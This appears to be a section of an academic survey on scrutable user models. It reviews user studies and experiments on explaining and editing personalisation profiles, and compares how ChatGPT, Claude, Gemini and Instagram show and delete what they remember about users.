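The five questions reflect designers' views, so they need checking against what users say. Eiband's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems* (2019), found little empirical research on the help people need with these systems in real use. Her method starts from problems people have had with Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant, so the problems reflect concerns that no interviewer suggested. She then consults users to check the problems and work out what would help.

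Most other researchers ask people directly, usually after showing them a system or explaining an idea, so the answers depend partly on what people have just been shown or told.

### Approval on request

For *Evaluating Three Scrutability and Three Privacy User Privileges*, Kyriacou, Davis and Tiropanis gave 107 students a prototype called SUMI around 2009. It let them gather the profiles that online shops and social networks held about them and pass these to educational software. Beforehand, 89% did not know what "scrutability" meant. After the researchers explained it, 80% thought it was a very good idea for services to offer it. After six practice tasks, 85% chose the most favourable answer when asked how much they valued it.

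These figures measure agreement with an attractive proposal. Nobody had to give anything up for the feature or use it a second time. In one task, the students inspected and approved the export of a profile to a program that forms study groups. Of those who tried the task, 94% approved of having this power, but only 60% understood the consequences of using it.

The students' own suggestions are probably a better guide to spontaneous interest than the 85%, because the students had to think of them, although they had just done six tasks about data sharing. About 22% wanted a service to explain how it would use their data before they agreed to an export, which is a form of the what-if question, and 31% wanted to be able to revoke access they had granted to another user.

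### News readers

Discussion groups give people more room to ask their own questions. In *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, Harambam and Makhortykh (2019) demonstrated a mock news site to 21 Dutch news readers in four groups. For each control, the moderators asked whether people understood it, whether it gave them a sense of control, and whether they would use it. One control showed a summary of the reader's history, with sliders for politics, sport and entertainment.

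Readers found the sliders simple at first, but they had more questions the longer they talked. They asked whether the profile drew on data from Facebook and Twitter, and whether the site tracked people who had not registered. One asked whether the program would still remember a history full of politics after the politics slider was turned all the way down. Another assumed that the sliders applied only from then on, and would have found it very odd if the old history still counted. In non-technical terms, these readers were raising the problem of the resolver, which is whether a correction overrides the stored evidence or is added to it.

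Another control let readers choose between recommendation methods. One method relied on "similar readers", and a participant wanted to know whether that meant people who search for the same things or people with the same income, education and neighbourhood. Another method, the "Diplomat", offered news from the other ideological side, which led someone to ask how the site knew their political leaning.

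Several readers wanted to see the profile to learn about themselves. They hoped to spot a bias in what they click on, or to compare their habits with a goal such as reading more about art. The answer to the knowledge question would be useful to them even if the recommendations never changed.

One participant would use the choice of methods on a Saturday afternoon but not on weekdays, and another said that having to open a menu each time was "one click too far". The articles on the mock site were placeholder text, so nobody could find out whether changing the settings improved what they read.

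Belgian research shows more clearly how the setting affects what people want to know. Storms, Alvarado and Monteiro-Krebs (2022), in *'Transparency is Meant for Control' and Vice Versa*, held two workshops with 11 Facebook users. The participants first kept a diary of the news in their feeds for a week. Before the second workshop they looked up the interests that Facebook ascribed to them for advertising, and during it they worked with cards listing possible goals for transparency. Nearly all wanted to know why items appeared in a particular order. Almost all were eager to know how the system characterised them, which categories it put them in and which data it used to do so. They feared that the system would pigeonhole them and narrow the range of news they saw.

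The researchers then built a clickable prototype from these ideas and tried it on 24 other people, most of them students. This time most participants cared more about steering the recommender than about knowing how it reached its conclusions. The why question came up only when the service did not work as expected.

Preparation is the most likely explanation for the difference. The workshop participants had spent about three weeks paying attention to how Facebook ranks and profiles people, while the others used a news app without such preparation. The groups also differed in who took part and what they had to do, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preparation. Still, the news app setting is closer to ordinary use, and it suggests that people don't become curious about a system's reasons until something goes wrong.

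Controls also raised new questions. One woman, who disliked "trivial" political news but was very interested in the "real" kind, could not tell what a thumbs-down on an article would remove. Another found the sliders complicated but would have used them to find out what the algorithm had inferred about her. Controls can also make people less curious. A third participant said she knew where the suggestions came from because she could configure everything herself, although she was looking at a mock-up. If seeing sliders stops people from asking why, a low rate of why questions does not show that they understand the system.

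### What chatbot users believe is stored

Many chatbot users are unsure whether there is any memory to ask about. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 about ChatGPT's memory, which extracts information from conversations and reuses it in later ones. Some believed that memory lasts only as long as a single conversation. Others thought their chats became training data, which would make them permanent and might expose them to strangers. People with technical experience more often described a program that picks out certain points and stores them separately, which is more accurate. Many admitted that they did not know, and one participant, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

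*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents the opposite mistake. In the programming chats it examines, some users began a new session by referring to an earlier one, as if the model could still see it. One pasted in a script that "you and i were working on earlier", then objected when the model described the code in general terms. The analysis excludes cases where users supplied the old conversation themselves, since they evidently did not expect the model to remember it. The users' messages show a false belief about what the system knows, though no interviewer had raised the subject. People who take the memory for granted have no reason to ask about it.

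Accurate beliefs can also go out of date. A user who understood ChatGPT's memory in 2025 may misunderstand it today, because OpenAI now offers a continually updated summary alongside its older list of separate saved items.

For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States who had told a chatbot something and later wanted it to forget. Some discovered only afterwards that the chatbot had kept the information, while others had not thought about storage when they shared it. Even after deleting it, some still wondered whether it was "truly gone" and wanted confirmation. Only people who had already had such an experience could take part, so the incidents illustrate the concern but do not measure how common it is. They also depend on memory, and miss cases in which someone would have objected had they known what the chatbot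 kept.

### What surprises them

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what the system remembered about them, and they expressed a strong need for visibility and control.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*. They asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to load their chat histories into a tool that extracted facts from the messages and drew further conclusions from those facts. Each conclusion linked to the messages behind it. Nearly all the participants rated twelve conclusions, six they chose and six the tool had scored as especially sensitive. The conclusions came from the researchers' tool, so participants were rating what a model could infer from their chats, which may differ from what ChatGPT had stored.

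People were mostly curious. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5 across 215 conclusions, yet 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one. This fits the findings of Chen and her colleagues, since someone can be comfortable with most of a user model and still be unpleasantly surprised by a single entry.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions that surprised them (an average of 1.74) than with intrusive conclusions they had expected (3.17). Their objection to the surprising ones shifted from what the system knew to how it could have known it, a concern that 15 of the 18 voiced. One woman had not expected that anyone could infer from her chats that she might be socially isolated. In terms of the five questions, the answer to a knowledge question had prompted a why question.

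### What they want to change

Kay argues that users should be able to change the models systems hold of them, partly because those models can contain errors. Errors did bother people in the research by Monteiro and colleagues. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant. Another wanted to tell the system that it had drawn a wrong conclusion from something she had asked about only once.

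People also saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 conclusions they judged accurate. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember family matters. Similarly, the incidents that Xu and colleagues collected show that a user may be happy for a chatbot to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed. People therefore want control to include keeping some true information out of a model, as well as correcting what is in it.

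Users also care about who else can use what a system knows about them. In the ratings by ChatGPT users, average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the chatbot's provider used a conclusion about them to improve conversations. It fell to 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the conclusion.

In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), people who used chatbots to talk about their feelings wanted finer control over the chatbot's memory than deletion allows. One did not want the chatbot to return to a painful topic the next time they spoke. Another wanted to block certain memories for a while and reactivate them later, since a person's readiness to hear about the past changes.

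The Chinese interviewees wanted explanations when the system used a memory. One complained that ChatGPT notifies users when it has updated its memory but doesn't show which memory it used for an answer. This interviewee had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Others wanted to know what the system had inferred and with how much confidence, and to be able to delete the inference. The interviewers had asked about each stage of an ideal memory system, from forming memories to updating them, which encourages requests at every stage.

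### How often each question comes up

The table gives the clearest count for each question, with the circumstances that tend to provoke it.

| Question | What tends to provoke it | Clearest count |
|---|---|---|
| Why question | A surprising inference, or a service that misbehaves | 15 of 18 ChatGPT users, after seeing inferences about themselves (Monteiro and colleagues) |
| Knowledge question | Seeing a profile, or learning that one exists | "Almost all" of 11 workshop participants, after preparation (Storms and colleagues) |
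| What-if question | A control with unclear effects, or a request to share data | 22% of 107 students, in their suggestions (Kyriacou and colleagues) |
| Other-people question | A feature that refers to "similar readers" | None |
| Control question | A wrong or unwelcome entry, or regret about a disclosure | All 11 workshop participants wanted more control (Storms and colleagues); 31% of 107 students suggested a way to withdraw access (Kyriacou and colleagues) |

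None of these counts measures how often people ask during ordinary use, because the researchers had always first shown participants a profile, a prototype or a set of inferences. The rows are also not comparable, because the 22% and the 31% each refer to one specific request, while the workshop figures cover any interest in the subject. They therefore don't show that people care less about what would happen than about why something did happen. Researchers could estimate the rate better by searching records of real conversations for such questions, with users' consent, as Xu and colleagues propose for incidents of regret.

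The what-if question is easy to miss in interviews because people seldom phrase it as a hypothetical. The reader who wondered about the politics slider and the woman puzzled by the thumbs-down were both about to change something and wanted to know the result first. For them, the what-if question was part of the control question, and a system that previewed the effect of a change would answer both questions.

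Evidence is thinnest on whether users ask what a system does for other people. The Dutch reader who asked about similar readers wanted to know how the site would classify them, and did not ask what it showed anyone else. Another participant in the same groups came closer to this question, worrying that people who choose news only from their own circles would become more polarised. In the interviews about chatbots, participants mentioned other people mainly as possible recipients of the user's data.

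This silence is weak evidence that people don't care. Someone who sees only their own front page or their own chat has no occasion to notice that the system treats others differently, as with Fred in the MyPlace example. Interviews about a person's own memory page also keep the conversation on that person. To find out whether people want to know what a system does for others, researchers would have to show them an example.

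## Experiments on whether people can find and use the answers

Interviews record what people would like to ask a system. In an experiment, researchers can also give people a working system and a task, then check whether they find the answer, understand it and get better results. Finding the answer means noticing that an explanation exists and reaching it. Researchers can test understanding by asking people to say what the system did or to predict what it would do. Better results might be a lesson that suits them or a news page with more relevant stories. People can achieve any of these without the others, and few experiments measure all three.

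### Marking what a lesson leaves out

Marek Czarkowski and Judy Kay built a series of web-based teaching programs, Tutor, Tutor2 and Tutor3. *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity* (Czarkowski and Kay, 2006) describes Tutor3 as a program in which students can always see exactly what it has adapted to them and what controls the adaptation, and can change it.

Tutor3 starts each unit with questions, such as whether the student wants to learn the material or revise it. The answers make up the entire user model. Lesson authors can mark any part of a page, even a single word, to appear only for students who gave certain answers. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* includes an example page from an introductory Unix course. One sentence on the page tells new learners what they will have "learnt" by the end of the course. Students who are revising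 see "revised" instead, along with an extra paragraph.

A link at the bottom of the page, "How was this page adapted to you?", opens a list of the profile questions that affected the page and the student's answers. Next to each answer, a "show me" link opens a copy of the page in a separate window, with the included text on a green background and the excluded text on red. If the student points at an icon in a coloured passage, a note gives the condition, for example that the text appears only if the student's objective is "revise". The note answers the why question, and the red text answers the what-if question by showing what the student would have read after giving a different answer. For control, an icon on every page leads back to the profile.

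The designers also wanted students to be able to ask "How might this system teach this to someone else?" The red text also answers this question. A student who is revising can see that a new learner reads "learnt" and doesn't get the extra paragraph. Because the lesson's author wrote every version in advance and attached the conditions to profile answers rather than named people, the student can see how Tutor3 treats a kind of reader without seeing any classmate's profile. Each window covers only one profile question, so a student curious about someone who differs in three answers has to compare three windows. A recommender that chooses from a million items has no prepared alternatives to colour in this way.

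### From a field trial to five people and a worksheet

In a field trial of the original Tutor, 113 students registered. About 33 of them (29%) explored the adaptation, and about nine of those (27% of the group that explored, or 8% of everyone who registered) checked what the program had included and where it had left something out.

These figures measure whether the nine students could find things, not whether they understood what they saw. The students could not have learnt what others were reading, because the first Tutor marked where it had left text out but did not show that text. Some students didn't realise that they could change the adaptation at any time by changing their answers.

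Tutor2 was supposed to fix these faults. When Czarkowski and Kay evaluated it, they found that users could not effectively scrutinise its adaptation, so they completely redesigned the explanations for Tutor3.

They tested the new design on five people, who thought aloud as they worked through a sheet of tasks. Two were adults with basic computer skills, two were in the third year of a computing degree, and one was at secondary school. All five played Fred, a fictitious student who wanted to learn Unix and had no interest in historical background, so they had the same profile and should have seen the same pages. The tasks were to find out what Tutor3 had adapted, to predict how a sentence would read if Fred were revising, and then to change his profile.

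| Participant | Finding the explanation | Reading the green and red text | Predicting the changed sentence | Changing the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, adult | Needed help | Partly understood it | No failure reported | Could not find the profile |
| 2, adult | Needed help | Understood it | No failure reported | Succeeded |
| 3, computing student | Needed help | Understood it late in the session | Failed | Succeeded |
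| 4, computing student | Found it alone | Understood it | Did not see that the explanation held the answer | Succeeded |
| 5, school pupil | Saw it unasked, through a browser fault | Understood it | No failure reported | Succeeded |

Finding the explanation was the main obstacle. Only one person found the link unaided, and the browser fault makes it impossible to say whether the school pupil would have. Even one of the computing students missed the link. This student worked by trial and error, changing an answer in the profile and then looking for differences in the lesson, which revealed the text that Tutor3 had added but not the text it had removed.

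The prediction task showed that someone can understand an explanation of what a system did and still not use it to work out what the system would do in a different case. Participant 4 could say which words Tutor3 had included and excluded, but did not realise that the excluded words showed what a different Fred would read.

Written notices did little to make people aware that they had control. The profile page said that students could change their answers at any time to influence the adaptation. Just after filling it in, one participant believed they could not influence the adaptation, another thought it might be possible but did not know how, and a third had not realised they could change their answers later. All three changed the profile successfully when the worksheet told them to.

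Five people are enough to expose faults in a design but too few to estimate how common those faults are. The session also didn't measure results, because nobody was trying to learn Unix for themselves. Czarkowski and Kay said their most striking finding was how hard it was to support scrutability, even with a user model this simple. The full title of their 2006 chapter ends with "Even If They Are Not Quite Ready For It Yet". They suggested a short tutorial but noted that it would help only if students did it.

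Czarkowski's doctoral thesis, *A scrutable adaptive hypertext* (2006), presents SASY, a framework for building scrutable web pages on any subject, and evaluates its graphical tools for inspecting and controlling the personalisation. Czarkowski argues that such tools should ideally need no training. They should work for people who have never used them or have not used them for a long time, because these are the people likely to use them in practice. Tutor3 did not meet this harder standard, since three of its five testers could not find the explanation without help.

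### Explanations in plain view

*How it Works*, by Tullio, Dey and colleagues, reports a six-week field experiment that bears on whether people still struggle to understand a system when its explanation is impossible to miss. Screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department showed, on a scale from red to green, how interruptible each manager currently was. The program estimated this from signs such as typing and the sound of talking, after learning from three months of the managers' own reports. The managers' staff used the screens, so any "why" question they had was about a model of somebody else.

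The screens in one building showed only the colour, while those in the other also named up to three inputs that had contributed most to the current estimate. The researchers repeatedly interviewed eight staff about how they thought the program worked. Over the weeks, people dropped some of their wrong guesses about what it was sensing, but those who saw the inputs did no better than those who did not. People who learnt of an input from the screen had usually forgotten it by the next week's interview, unless it was sound.

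Their broader theories hardly changed. One person believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand from inside the office. This person was in the group that saw the inputs, and took them for the manager's reasons for choosing the colour. Another decided that the program did not use sound, because the display had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office. She had run a sensible experiment but drawn the wrong conclusion. The program did use sound, but a single input need not change the overall estimate.

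The experiment had four people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the misunderstandings suggest why a list of inputs may not be enough. The screens showed which signs mattered, but not how the program combined them or how it had learnt to. Tullio and colleagues also suspect that the information was too low-level to change anyone's basic understanding of the system.

Teaching people the mechanism directly worked better. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) built an internet radio service called AuPair. Users could rate songs, ask for something more energetic, or tell a station to prefer or avoid music matching certain words. The study recruited 62 people, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and a randomly assigned group had another 15 minutes on how the program worked,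 including how it judged artists to be similar and where its descriptions of them came from. Both groups used AuPair at home for several days after the lessons.

The researchers measured understanding by describing goals, such as getting more music by artists similar to the Beatles, and asking participants which of four actions would best achieve each one. The group with the extra lesson scored higher right after the lesson and on the fifth day. Neither group's average changed significantly between the two tests, so using the service did not make up for the missing lesson.

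The group without the extra lesson became more confident in their account of the program, although their understanding did not significantly improve. They rated their confidence at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 by the fifth. The other group's ratings were 5.6 and 5.3. Asking people whether they understand a system is therefore a poor way to measure their understanding.

Better understanding did not clearly lead to better results. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the music. People whose test scores rose most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort, but this explained only about 7% of the variation in their answers. The relationship might also exist because people learn more from a station that responds well to them. Kulesza and colleagues considered whether making adjustments had taught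 people how AuPair worked, but thought this unlikely because the number of adjustments was unrelated to the change in scores in the group without the extra lesson.

AuPair's small music library may have hidden some of the benefit, because understanding how to ask for an artist does not help if the service has none of that artist's songs. AuPair had songs by about 5,300 artists, compared with more than 80,000 on the commercial service Pandora. One participant praised the system but wanted more music.

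### An office that explains its fan

Explanations can also fail because of the form they take. Cheverst, Byun and colleagues (2005), in *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour*, built a system that learns when someone likes to have an office fan or heater on. It records temperature, light, noise and what the person does, then derives rules from the record. When a rule applies, the system suggests an action or, if the user prefers, carries it out and reports it. The user can see the rule behind a suggestion and the records that support it, and can tell the system never to use that rule again. These features cover much of the why question and the control question for a user model made of readable rules.

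Four of the developers used the system in their own offices for about a month. The researchers then gave a questionnaire to those four and to 26 people who had never used the system but saw a description and pictures of its screens. Over 90% said they needed to be able to control such a system. Comparing ways to show a rule, 69% found a plain sentence clear, such as "the fan came on because the room was hot and humid". A tree diagram was clear to 59%, and a table of if-then conditions to only 10%. The system's own screen for inspecting rules used a very similar table.

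The questionnaire recorded whether people found each format clear but did not test whether they had read it correctly. Such answers may be unreliable, because in the AuPair experiment people became more confident without understanding more. A better test would be to show people a rule in each format and ask them whether the fan would come on in a cool but humid room.

### When users edit their own profiles

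Giving people control over a user model should improve results if they know better than the program what they want. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested this with YourNews, a website that built a profile of keywords from the articles each person had opened. Important keywords appeared in larger type. Users could add a keyword or remove one with a click, and the recommendations changed at once. They could also see the main keywords of any article before opening it, which helped them predict the effect of an edit.

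Ten graduate students acted as information analysts, collecting articles for a report on school shootings and another on contaminated food. Each student used the editable version for one topic and an otherwise identical version that hid the profile for the other. They had 15 minutes per topic in each of two sessions, which simulated visits to the site nine days apart. Three people had rated the relevance of the articles, so the researchers could score both the program's recommendations and the students' reports.

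| Measure | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles in the report that were relevant | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Share of main events covered, school security | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Share of main events covered, food contamination | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Articles the student left within ten seconds, second session | 49% | 55% |

The editable version did worse on every measure in the table, and its recommendations were also worse. In the second session, more than nine in ten of the top recommendations were relevant on average when the profile was hidden, and significantly fewer were relevant when students could edit it.

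The more students edited, the worse their recommendations tended to be. The link was strong for school security and weak for food contamination, with five students in each group. One student made 16 changes, 15 of them removals, and only 30% of the top 20 recommendations were relevant. Without that student's results, the downward trend for the topic would be about half as steep. Two others on the same topic changed nothing and got 94% and 100%. It is also uncertain whether editing caused the poor recommendations, because people with poor recommendations have more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions avoids that problem, because the researchers assigned them at random.

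Part of the apparent harm may come from how the experiment defined relevance. Suppose a student has read five articles about contaminated spinach and removes "spinach" to find something new. If the next articles are about other things, the relevance score falls, even though the edit did what the student wanted. Ahn and colleagues raise this possibility because YourNews kept recommending stories the students already knew, which several found frustrating. But it can't easily explain why their reports covered fewer of the main events, since clearing away repeated stories should have helped them find more.

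Students nevertheless rated their overall experience with the editable version slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. Many said in interviews that it gave them more control but not enough, because they had expected their edits to have a larger effect. Their enthusiasm for adding keywords fell significantly between the sessions. They found the keywords behind each article more useful than the view of their whole profile.

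Ahn and colleagues had hoped that immediate feedback would solve a problem found in an earlier experiment by Annika Waern, in which people edited their profiles but saw the effect only after a delay. By their account, Waern found that editing could improve a bad or incomplete profile but typically harmed a good one, and that people could not tell which kind they had. Students using YourNews saw the new list immediately, but this didn't help. Ahn and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the students could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007) studied another news system with an editable profile and also advised caution. Brusilovsky worked on both systems, so the two results are not fully independent.

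Editing can also help. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin, in which people searching for documents did 15% better when they could see and change the extra search terms the program proposed. A plausible reason for the difference is that a search term affects only the current search, while a keyword in a profile keeps affecting later recommendations. Removing the keyword affects every article that contains it, including ones the reader has not yet seen and would have wanted.

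The YourNews experiment is also a narrow test of whether users can correct a model, because the students were not working with their own tastes. The researchers chose the topics, none of the students had a particular interest in them, and other people decided what was relevant. In the music experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, only the listener could judge the recommendations, so the researchers had to rely on reported satisfaction, which may reflect the pleasure of having controls. An experiment could avoid both problems by mixing the recommendations from before and after a user's edit into one list and asking the user to rate each item without knowing which set it came from.

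Text profiles and chatbot memories need the same test. A sentence such as "tired of stories about food safety" is easier to understand than a list of weighted keywords, but the person who wrote it may not foresee everything it excludes. Monteiro and colleagues collected comfort ratings from ChatGPT users, but these ratings don't measure whether people would have found such inferences on their own, or whether correcting them would have improved the chatbot's answers.

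### Is scrutiny a distraction?

The case against scrutiny is that studying a program's model of its users takes time away from what they are using the program to do. Czarkowski's thesis grants that users may seldom scrutinise for this reason. In the trial of the first Tutor, 71% of the registered students never explored the adaptation. The students using YourNews had only 15 minutes per topic, so editing took time from reading, which may be one reason their reports were worse. The lost reading time can't explain why the program's own recommendations were also worse.

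Cheverst and colleagues saw the same conflict in the office. An early version of their system interrupted users with a box they had to answer before they could continue working, which they strongly disliked. The researchers moved the messages to a small separate screen. In their questionnaire, over 60% strongly preferred to see the record of their behaviour only occasionally and when they asked for it. Yet 75% wanted the system to ask before it acted, which would also interrupt them. People seem more willing to accept a brief question about an upcoming action than an account of the data behind it. One respondent doubted that anyone using a washing machine wants to know how it decides when to stop the water, but thought it useful to know that the machine can save water on half loads.

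The effort that scrutiny takes varies with the task. A research group at the University of Manitoba reports from its experiments that the usefulness of explanations depends heavily on the context and the user. *Scrutable User Models and Personalised Item Recommendation in Mobile Lifestyle Applications* (Wasinger, Wallbank and colleagues, 2013) describes an app that recommends restaurant dishes from a user model the diner can adjust. Someone choosing dinner is already thinking about what they like to eat, so adjusting the model takes little extra effort. Learning how a system works also need not make it more tiring to use. In the AuPair experiment, people who had the extra lesson reported no more mental effort than the others.

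Czarkowski answers the objection by arguing that scrutiny matters when the user needs it, for example to correct the system's mistakes. Trials of the news app by Storms and colleagues support this, since people asked why only when the app went wrong. But this makes it more important that explanations are easy to find, because a user who needs one will probably never have looked for it before and will be in the middle of something else. Most of the Tutor3 testers needed help even though they had a worksheet that told them to look for the adaptation.

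The reply also depends on people noticing when something has gone wrong. The YourNews students apparently didn't, and neither did the people in Waern's experiment. Omissions are even harder to notice. If Fred has wrongly told Tutor3 that he has no interest in history, his lessons will leave out the historical passages, and the page will look normal to him. He will find the missing text, shown in red, only if he opens the explanation without a particular reason.

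Small signals can help without demanding attention. Tutor3 shows either a link to an explanation or a note that it has not adapted the page at the bottom of every lesson. The office system shows "I have just turned on the fan for you" on its side screen and gives the reason on request. Both offer the explanation close to the adaptation, when a person might wonder about it. To test whether such signals are enough, researchers could plant an error in the user model, give people ordinary work, and count how many notice the error before anyone mentions the model.

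## What deployed services disclose, and what the law requires

The programs in those experiments had about a hundred users at most. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have hundreds of millions, and each of the three now has a settings page where people can read and edit some of what it remembers. The companies' help pages are good evidence of which controls users have, but not that the list on the screen matches what the system uses. They are most useful where a company admits that the two differ.

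### What three chatbots show

A chatbot can personalise an answer using a saved item, such as "has a daughter at university", or using old conversations that it searches or summarises when they seem relevant. Saved items are easy to list, but material from old conversations is harder to show because there may be no entry for it until the chatbot uses it.

ChatGPT uses both. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can correct the newer memory summary, but it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources the page does not show individually. A response can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A list called Sources may appear below the response to show which were used, but it may also be incomplete. Jane could read the whole summary, find nothing about her health, and still get a restaurant suggestion influenced by an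 old chat about her stomach.

Some uses of memory are especially hard to notice. ChatGPT can put remembered details into its web searches, which personalises the results before Jane sees them. Even with Memory switched off, it can still use context for what OpenAI calls limited safety and security purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim for Claude. *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* tells users that everything Claude remembers appears under a list of topics, which they can open, edit or delete. On paid plans Claude can also search old chats, but the search is visible in the conversation and the answer links to the chats it used. By default Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or religion. Users can switch this on, and then they see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. *Claude's memory works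 everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who wants recipes to take account of a gluten allergy. The notice puts the explanation next to the event, as Tutor3 and the office system did.

An outsider could test the claim of completeness by telling Claude an unusual fact, switching off the search of old chats, and looking for signs of the fact in later answers when no topic contains it.

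Gemini's equivalent is newer. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts personal details into categories such as work and relationships, lets users edit them and keeps a history of changes. Google says the page is available only to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge also found it working on a free account elsewhere, in a browser though not in the mobile app. *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that a separate page for things people had explicitly asked Gemini to remember was still in development in October.

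Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Gemini generates "personalised insights" from past chats and may use sensitive information from them. For material from connected Google apps, Google's *Personal Intelligence* says only that Gemini "will try to" reference or explain what it used. Google does not offer that feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. An older help page, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, says that the label marking an answer as based on saved information sometimes appears by mistake. A false label is worse than a missing one for users trying to correct the system's model of them, because it sends them to the wrong entry.

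| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can read | A summary or a list of saved memories | Topics | A summary, for eligible users |
| What else can shape an answer | Past chats, files, connected apps | Past chats, on paid plans | Past chats, saved instructions, connected apps |
| What can appear with the answer | Sources, possibly incomplete | The search itself, with links to the chats | A reference or explanation, which Gemini "will try to" give |
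| Effect of deleting a chat | Saved memories from it may remain | Memories from it remain | Gemini stops personalising from that chat |

The last row matters most to someone who regrets a disclosure. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the summary, other chats, archived chats, files and connected apps. In the notation used earlier, a deletion from u does not last if the fact is still in E. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but does not delete the source.

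Claude's older memory, which some business customers still have, was a summary the system rebuilt daily from the user's chats, so deleting a chat also removed its contribution. The newer topics are easier to read and correct one by one, but they remain after the user deletes the chats they came from. Anthropic could link each topic to its source chats, much as Personis keeps the origin of every item, and offer to delete both together.

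### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, to find out what the service records in practice. The participants used their legal right of access to obtain the data from OpenAI, then donated it. The logs recorded each time ChatGPT called its memory tool, which gave 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

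ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without a detectable request from the user. The researchers looked for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" in the user's message, so they would have missed requests phrased differently and could have counted irrelevant uses of "save" as requests. Neither error is likely to explain so high a percentage. Yet OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The company's longer help page mentions that ChatGPT can save details with or without a request. Someone who read only the short description would have no reason to look for entries they had not requested.

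Dash and colleagues report that OpenAI's policy is for ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. They found health, religion or another legally protected category of data in 7% of entries, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample. About half of all entries described something psychological, most often a wish or a goal. One recorded that a person relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had limited access to their doctors.

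The entries were mostly accurate. A second model, checked by hand on 50 examples, rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased by the user and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. This is a better measure than the headline figure, which is that 84% were directly grounded in what users had written. That figure comes from matching words in an entry against the person's whole history, and a long history contains most common words. When entries were matched against only the message that triggered them, the figure fell to 47%. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but on a settings page it looks as definite as a fact the user stated.

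Dash and colleagues also built a tool that warns users of such inferences. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, so the tool can predict what a message might lead ChatGPT to store and suggest a safer wording. For example, it rewrites "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. Users can therefore ask a what-if question before sending a message, although the imitation is rough, with predicted entries only about 60% similar to the real ones.

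The donated logs cover only saved entries. They omit what ChatGPT draws from past chats without saving it, which the newer summary relies on and users find hardest to inspect.

### Feeds with editable interests

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) presents Your Algorithm, which brings something close to a text profile to a very large feed. The feature shows an AI-written summary of the topics that influence a person's recommendations, and the person can type in topics to see more or less of. A post recommended because of a listed interest carries a label such as "From Running". The feature began with short videos in December 2025 and covered the whole app by June 2026.

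The label connects a post to an entry in the user model, which many recommenders never do, but it doesn't show the evidence behind that entry. A user who has never run therefore cannot find out why Instagram inferred an interest in running. Posts without a label have no such explanation. Because a language model writes the summary, some influences on the ranking may not be described by any topic. People can also share their interests publicly, which lets friends compare their user models but not see each other's feeds.

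Instagram promises that recommendations will adapt to such changes. The editing test described earlier for text profiles would check whether they do, and researchers have run similar tests on other services.

### Do the explanations and controls work?

In an early test of Facebook's ad explanations, *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought advertisements aimed at volunteers, so they knew exactly which criteria had selected each person. They compared these criteria with the answer Facebook gave under "Why am I seeing this?". The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basics such as age and place, Facebook named at most one of the advertiser's chosen attributes, apparently the most common one. If an advertiser had selected people who use a mobile phone and are interested in debt relief, the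 explanation could mention only the phone. The page that listed users' interests also left out attributes that Facebook had bought from data brokers.

Facebook stopped offering advertisers those brokers' categories in 2018, and from 2019 it listed more of the matching criteria. But a complete list would explain less now than it would have then, because Meta's own models play a larger part in choosing who sees an advertisement within the audience the advertiser defines.

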